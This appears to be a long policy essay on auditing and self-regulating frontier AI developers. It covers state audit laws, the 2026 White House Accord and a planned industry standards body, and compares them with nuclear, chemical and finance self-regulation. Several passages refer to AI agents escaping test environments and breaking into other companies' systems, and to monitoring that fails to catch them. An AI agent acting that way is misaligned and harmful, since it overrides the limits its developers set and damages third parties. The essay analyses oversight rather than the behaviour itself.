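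Supporters of audits reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the threat of losing its reputation is not always enough to keep an auditor honest, since Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Damage to its reputation was also not the only cause of Andersen's collapse, because the firm faced criminal charges for destroying documents.

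Andersen had also earned large consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

The new AI laws adopt only part of this approach. AB 1405 stops auditors from checking their own work, so Goodfire could not carry out a covered audit of a training process it had helped OpenAI fix. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a "financial interest" in each other but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. California can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but neither state provides for routine inspections of auditors' work.

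Refusing payment removes some of the pressure on auditors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company could still end that access if it disliked the findings. A stronger solution would have a regulator choose the auditor and pay it from fees charged to all large developers. Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running its law, so it would only need to extend that system.

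### Too few auditors and no agreed tests

The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. As an association of AI companies, it has an interest in keeping requirements modest, but the investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports its claim. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one researcher as saying the agents' work was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

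The shortage is a reason to phase audits in, as Illinois does, but not to abandon them. Only a few companies train models large enough for the law to cover. Accountants can also do part of the work, such as checking dates and approvals, while specialists judge the safety tests. Nuclear plants get experienced inspectors by borrowing staff from other operators, but AI companies would be more reluctant to admit their rivals' staff.

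When there are few auditors, a regulator may also hesitate to remove a bad one if nobody can replace it. After Andersen collapsed, only four accounting firms of its size remained. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors. Licensing could eventually bring more auditors into the market, but it would not give them the expertise they need.

Businesses also object that AI auditing lacks objective standards. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust.

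She is largely right about tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI notes that a test's result depends on how hard the evaluators try to bring out an ability and on the software they connect to the model. For GPT-5.5, the choice of software materially changed its measured hacking performance. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about the same model. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the methods and effort behind each result, which would at least help readers see why evaluators disagree.

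An auditor can still check many promises without settling how dangerous a model is. In the example at the start, the auditor needs to establish whether experts tested the model before staff used it widely. It can do this even if people disagree about whether the test was good enough.

Under this approach, a company with a vague framework can pass easily. Auditors checking the clause that OpenAI called "ambiguous" would face the same dispute over its meaning. Annual audits could also strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives companies to promise less, unless the law or an agreed standard sets a minimum. SB 813's working groups are supposed to identify standards for auditors, but the law gives them no power to decide how safe a developer has to be.

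### Protecting companies' secrets

Companies also worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, a real risk because the same small group of specialists works with several developers. During the summer review of its monitoring system, OpenAI had staff accompany the researchers, who used company-issued devices that never left its premises. Illinois allows similar restrictions.

These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies will struggle to defend its conclusions later, especially if the company disputes them. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, while Illinois lets a developer forbid them from keeping anything. A firm that wanted to use one audit for both states could find it impossible to comply with both rules. Storing the evidence in a locked archive at the developer's offices might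 solve this if the developer could not alter the evidence and the auditor could return to it.

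## The 2026 White House Accord and the planned industry standards body

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to work voluntarily with an outside auditor when they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Accord's title has little to do with AI that far exceeds human ability.

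The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main clauses, under which each company sets up four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
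2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss an AI agent that escaped from a test. OpenAI had a failure of this kind in July, when it learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Under the Accord, the auditor would tell the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed its monitoring. Directors who had read the auditor's report couldn't easily claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

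But the board can keep the auditor's report private, because none of the four layers requires the company to disclose the findings to the public, the government or its competitors. The Accord also sets no penalty if the company doesn't change its monitoring.

### What the auditor would check

Business Standard points out that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use six different tests. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so a common test may come later.

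A deeper problem is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the company designs its monitoring to catch only the most obvious misbehaviour, and the monitoring does so, the company passes. The auditor has no stricter standard to apply, because the Accord sets no capability threshold and no level of risk at which a company must delay a model.

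The word "independent" is also open to wide interpretation. Illinois prohibits audit fees that depend on the result, but the Accord has no rule about fees. It has the board committee oversee the auditor but doesn't specify who chooses or pays the auditor. Even independent directors may be in a weak position at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who displease him.

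### The deadlines set in December

The four layers originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of the White House task force on AI met representatives of all six companies and agreed on some dates. Those below come from the White House statement, which CNA quotes.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce how they will introduce the controls | 31 December 2026 |
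| Technical controls | Have "minimum internal standards" in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Some of these promises are weaker than they appear. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the statement and shows that the December announcement needs to contain only a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so auditors who start on time may have no finished standard to check against. If "internal" standards means that each company writes its own, the six standards may differ.

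OpenAI has already started on the third layer with its four outside evaluators, but they will not check whether it follows its own safety commitments. The Accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor and gives nobody the authority to decide whether OpenAI's agreements are enough.

Press reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the Accord itself "nonbinding". LaCasse adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline. Without a known consequence, the deadlines are effectively voluntary.

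They could still influence what the government does next. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle rapid progress in AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. If a company has no auditor by then, the task force will have direct evidence of how well a voluntary arrangement works. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

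### Improvements on the 2023 commitments

The Accord fixes several weaknesses of the promises that companies made to the Biden White House, but it also drops a useful one.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 6 |
| Stage covered | Red-teaming for public releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Who checks | Nobody | Internal team, outside auditor or evaluator, board committee |
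| What companies publish | Reports on significant new models | A roadmap for technical controls |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December and 31 January |
| Penalty | None | None |

The second row matters most for safety because the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing models. The Accord directly covers agents inside a company's own test environments, whereas a company could have kept its 2023 promise to red-team new public models without monitoring any of those agents.

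The Accord also makes it harder for the companies to argue that their promises have lapsed. The 2023 commitments last only until regulations cover the same issues. In the Accord, the companies accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws", but they commit to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

The Accord has no rule on publication, which is a step back from 2023, when five of its six signatories promised to report on their new models. Those five may still be bound by that promise, at least morally. The sixth, xAI, never made the promise and released Grok 4 without the usual report of test results, so a publication rule would have been especially useful in its case.

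Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. The December dates are precise, and anyone can check whether a company has announced its roadmap. But outsiders can confirm that an auditor or a board committee exists only if the company discloses it, and they can't tell whether either is doing its job. A competitor deciding whether to take costly precautions of its own would learn very little from the Accord.

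The White House met leading AI companies in August to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. The text of the Accord, however, is public.

A company that ignores the Accord also takes some legal risk. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on allegedly misleading statements about safety. A company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor could face a similar claim, even though the Accord does not legally require one.

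### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the six companies want something closer to a regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he wanted the government to back it. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision.

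OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's report, which The Next Web had not independently verified.

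A detailed account in Chinese, by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the body's planned tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- clarify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

A body that interpreted companies' promises could have settled the dispute over the "ambiguous" clause in OpenAI's framework before the model came out. Certified auditors and shared incident rules would give the Accord some of the common standards it lacks.

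The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some people in the industry think it lacks the money and expertise to keep up. If the Authority took over the tests, the government could end up relying on results from a body funded by the companies it tests.

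The list of possible leaders is also based on unnamed sources:

| Possible role | People under discussion |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, chair or other senior post | Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Friedberg, an investor |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes, the founder of METR; Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who advises the government's testing centre |

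ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautions that they had not formally contacted everyone on the list. Christiano knows the subject well, but he would be advising a body that judges OpenAI while sitting on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He could avoid that conflict by leaving the board or taking no part in decisions about OpenAI.

### Would the Authority have any power?

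Government oversight was part of the original plan. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 says the process stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. Both accounts could be true, since the executives' opposition may have reduced support for the order within the administration.

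Losing that oversight would weaken the body. A government agency could have rejected rules that favoured the largest companies, and its supervision might have made the arrangement easier to defend against antitrust claims.

The Authority's enforcement powers are also unknown. Expulsion from FINRA can put brokers out of business, because they generally need to belong to it to deal with the public. But an AI company expelled from the Authority for hiding a serious incident could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt it only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership. Until they do, the Authority would be most useful in a stag hunt, where each company would cooperate if it expected the others to, because it could provide reliable information about rivals.

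Membership is also unsettled. The sources expect the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. Meta would be a reluctant member anyway. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

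Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Gomez has a stake in the outcome because he competes with all three companies, but his concern is reasonable. A body they founded would decide which models count as frontier models and what tests they must pass, and an expensive test that Google can afford might keep a smaller company out of the market.

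One person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies set up earlier with Microsoft, doubts that another organisation will help much. The person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. The criticism has some force because the Forum already exists. To be worth creating, the new Authority would have to do things the Forum has not done, such as certifying auditors.

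### The Dumfries House Principles

The same companies also took part in a British initiative. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, ran further confidential discussions and published ten principles on 4 December, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). LaCasse credits the foundation with drafting them and names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

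The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to always be in control. They also cover work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of benefits. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they urge developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

IT-Online reports that the principles aim to set out values and limits for judging future choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. They would be hard to enforce as written. On a literal reading, every escape of an OpenAI agent during testing would violate the principle that humans must always be in control. A more lenient reader might count only the cases in which the company could not regain control. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now have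 to put them into practice, starting by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

The Paris call for AI safety and security is another voluntary declaration, but it asks for more definite action. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, backed it. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

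### The administration's case for self-policing

Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" and wants AI companies to police themselves. He argues mainly that the United States must stay ahead of China and that a slowdown would risk its lead. He has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". Huang, whose company sells the chips that most developers use, calls predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific.

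The Accord fits this position well because it starts from the idea that every company is responsible for its own technology and sets no joint limit on the pace of development. That helps explain why Zuckerberg, who opposes industry-wide coordination, could sign it. He called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

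The best practical argument for a voluntary agreement is speed. The companies are due to have outside auditors three months after signing the Accord, at least a year before the first audits in Illinois. A short text is also easier to revise than a statute when models change every few months. But the companies have moved quickly partly because the Accord lets them decide the difficult questions, such as how strict the controls should be.

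Competition with China is a better argument against a long pause than against audits. Checking whether a company's monitoring works doesn't have to delay its next model much. An American company also gains no advantage over its Chinese rivals when its agents break into other American companies.

### The case for a federal statute

On 4 December Bill Gates published an open letter proposing a federal law with a separate AI regulator, mandatory safety disclosures and human oversight, LaCasse reports. Gates wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible but feels differently about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also called for the government to establish safety standards and a regulatory body.

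Unlike the Accord, a statute could cover companies that refuse to sign, let officials see audit reports, and punish companies that ignore those reports. It could also set a common limit without the antitrust risk of a private agreement. These advantages depend on how the statute is written. If Congress merely copied the Accord's four layers into law, auditors would still be checking a company's controls against its own intentions.

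Bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. *United States*, Tam's overview of frontier AI rules, lists independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before a model's release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems among the bills' proposed requirements. None of the bills in his overview had become law. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including those that would make safety reviews mandatory, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

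Democrats will lead the next Congress, which may improve the chances of a new bill. Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The narrowest proposals may have the best chance. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, to set strong security standards for autonomous agents and speed up the use of AI for cyber defence. Their letter concerned critical infrastructure and banks, which politicians can agree to protect even if they disagree about the long-term dangers of AI.

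### Federal moves to override state laws

Any federal bill also has to settle what happens to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. Neither an executive order nor a voluntary agreement such as the Accord can repeal a state statute by itself. Tam's overview still treats California's law as in force.

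AI companies would benefit from a single national rule, so they have a reason to accept stricter federal duties in exchange for an end to state regulation. Whether the public would gain depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A federal statute that overrode SB 53 and required only the Accord's four layers would end California's duties to report incidents and publish safety frameworks, because the Accord includes neither duty.

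## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and finance

The AI laws that carry fines became enforceable only in 2026, so their long-term effect on companies' behavior is not yet known. Three American industries have a longer record of regulating themselves. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, chemical manufacturers share a code of conduct called Responsible Care, and stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Demis Hassabis suggested as a model for an AI standards body.

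### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of it. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant.

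INPO sends a team of experienced operators, some of them on loan from other companies, to watch people work and compare what they see with written performance objectives. The team briefs senior managers and gives the plant a numerical grade. INPO then follows up on the problems the team found. It keeps the grades confidential, which probably makes staff more willing to talk openly.

The grades still reach a chief executive's peers, whose opinion matters most to them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual conference at which INPO ranks the plants from best to worst in a closed session of chief executives. The head of the worst plant has to sit through the ranking in front of peers whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident.

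*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) attributes the members' compliance largely to this shared danger. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs. Over time the companies also came to share ideas about how a responsible operator behaves, which Rees calls an industrial morality.

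The companies also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must help pay for a serious accident at any one plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says insurance rates help hold members to account. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government regulation of nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which would make membership compulsory in practice.

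INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can close them. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as a form of self-regulation through peer review, but the NRC keeps legal responsibility for oversight. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

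Peer pressure alone was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

It is hard to tell how much INPO has improved safety, because the whole industry joined at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The economists Wolak and Taylor compare nuclear power with finance and credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. But INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining, after years of inspections by INPO and the NRC.

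### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had a similar reason to act together. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

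The original programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but had never expelled one.

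King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cut pollution faster than other companies. They used a federal database of factories' self-reported toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size, branch of the industry and year.

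The companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than average, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half during the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it.

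The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. The gap was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies. That analysis draws only on companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

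### Separating the programme from the companies that joined

Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is unreliable. The programme will look less effective than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, and more effective if they joined because they were already about to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care adds less work for Dow, because it has to do some of that work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also belongs to a member, although nothing in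 Louisiana has changed. Such plants therefore help to show the effect of membership itself.

Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by an average of 4% a year, so the increase equals more than three years of reductions. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't use what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to cut pollution at one in Louisiana. If companies did this, the estimate would make membership's effect on pollution look better than it was, so such sharing cannot easily explain the increase.

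King and Lenox suggest how a programme against pollution could increase it. Membership can act as a "smoke screen", because a member accused of causing damage can reply that it follows the industry's accepted practice. If activists and courts then put less pressure on the company, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

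In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The researchers used a model to estimate that members ran much more dangerous plants, which would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme and had 1.32 with it. Members probably did run more dangerous plants, since companies with more to fear from an accident had more to gain from joining. But the 69% estimate holds only if their plants would otherwise have had almost four times as many accidents as other plants.

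The result is also statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone is not significant. A comparison of member plants with similar non-member plants found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than the larger estimate.

The findings on accidents and pollution can both be right. An accident damages the company's own plant and can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so the company saves money by preventing it. Prevention often takes little more than attention from managers, which Responsible Care encouraged because chief executives signed the annual reports and pressed laggards at quarterly meetings. Workers also had an interest in safer plants. Cutting pollution, by contrast, can mean rebuilding a production process, and the law did not limit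 several of the chemicals involved, so the company often paid for improvements that mainly benefited other people.

### What outside certification added

The association announced a stricter programme in 2002. Members had to set up a formal management system for safety and the environment, and from 2005 accredited outside auditors had to certify it. The auditors visited both headquarters and plants. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

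Two studies compared members with non-members before and after this change:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

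Neither study proves that certification did nothing, and a modest effect on accidents would be hard to detect because accidents are rare. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study, auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not that it has reached any particular level of emissions. This is a plausible reason for the disappointing results. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors were partly checking things that companies already had to do.

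Certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and two careful studies found that plants certified to that standard cut pollution more than uncertified plants did. The evidence from Responsible Care is therefore a warning about what auditors check and doesn't show that outside audits fail in general.

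### Finance and the powers of FINRA

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged its regulatory arm with that of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private body that gets most of its money from industry fees and fines, but its power comes from federal law. Securities firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and more than 3,000 do.

FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can demand their records. It can fine or expel a firm and suspend or bar individual brokers. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included misleading customers, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. The fine was nearly 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue.

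The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most rule changes. The SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can inspect and punish both FINRA and its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private body with this much power over companies therefore needs public oversight for legal as well as practical reasons.

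FINRA's record is mixed. It publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, and Egan, Matvos and Seru used these in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to show that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year, so firms often hire people whose records they could have checked. We can't tell from these figures how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because membership is compulsory and there is no comparable group outside it.

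FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member. He ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to regulate. The SEC had that authority but missed repeated warnings, so a fraud can go undetected even with two layers of supervision.

In 2004 the SEC introduced a voluntary scheme for supervising the largest investment banks as whole corporate groups, and five of them joined. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, ended the scheme and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work. He attributed the scheme's failure partly to the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked.

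*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history supports this argument, since FINRA gets most of its strength from the SEC and federal law.

### Which conditions matter

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
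| Can a company stay out? | Hardly, if it needs insurance | Yes | Not if it deals with the public |
| Who checks? | Experienced operators | The company itself, joined by outside auditors from 2005 | FINRA's examiners |
| Who learns about poor performance? | Other members' chief executives | Mainly the association | The public, once FINRA disciplines someone |
| What can a poor performer lose? | Standing, cheap insurance and, if the NRC acts, its right to operate | Its membership, in theory | Money or its right to trade |
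| Who stands behind the scheme? | The NRC | No agency with a formal role | The SEC |

INPO and Responsible Care differ on every row of the table, so the three cases cannot show which of these differences matters most. Studies of Responsible Care are more informative because they compare different results within one programme.

These findings suggest that a scheme without penalties mainly gets companies to do what already benefits them. Preventing accidents saved members money, and members may have had fewer accidents. Cutting pollution often didn't save them money, and they seem to have done no better at it than non-members. In a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary code without penalties would need some other way to change the payoffs.

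Self-regulation usually depends on an outsider with the power to punish. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone coerces the minority who would otherwise free-ride. At Peach Bottom, the NRC applied that coercion when INPO could not. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, similarly argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. It adds that they need impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

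The checks have to examine what companies do in practice. INPO's inspectors watch operators at work, and FINRA's can check whether a broker's trades follow FINRA's rules. By contrast, Responsible Care's auditors certified a management system, and researchers found no change in emissions or accidents. Leaving also has to have serious consequences, or the worst performers can quit when the checks become uncomfortable, as the investment banks could.

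### How AI compares

There are fewer frontier AI developers than the dozens of companies that founded INPO, which gives them one advantage over the nuclear industry. Members of a small group can watch one another more easily, and each has a larger stake in the result.

AI developers share a reputation only in part. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, California sued OpenAI alone. A developer that can win customers after a rival's accident is not, in Rees's sense, a hostage of that rival. A disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island might change this, but an industry body would be most useful before one happened. Shared insurance like that under the Price-Anderson Act would give developers a common financial interest sooner.

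A shared reputation can also lead companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox compare the chemical industry with a fishing community. Fishermen who overfish soon have nothing left to catch, whereas chemical companies suffer from their own pollution only if it damages their reputation. Their industry association could therefore help them by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. An AI industry body with a large communications budget and no power over its members could do the same.

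The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is that AI developers compete on speed. A developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled. Closing a reactor for repairs cost a company money, but it didn't lose customers to a competitor, so it could lend inspectors to other companies and share its mistakes without helping a rival.

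Competition does not have to ruin such a system. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that sold power in those markets bought some of the reactors. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at these plants. But INPO was well established by then, and the new owners profited from reliable operation because a reactor that breaks down earns nothing. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from releasing a model early even if its tests were poor.

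The oil industry may be a closer parallel, because oil companies compete directly. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a national commission recommended that the industry create a self-policing body like INPO. In *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, Morse stresses that the commission meant this body to supplement government regulation. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group. INPO, by contrast, deals only with nuclear safety, which Ellis considers one reason it works.

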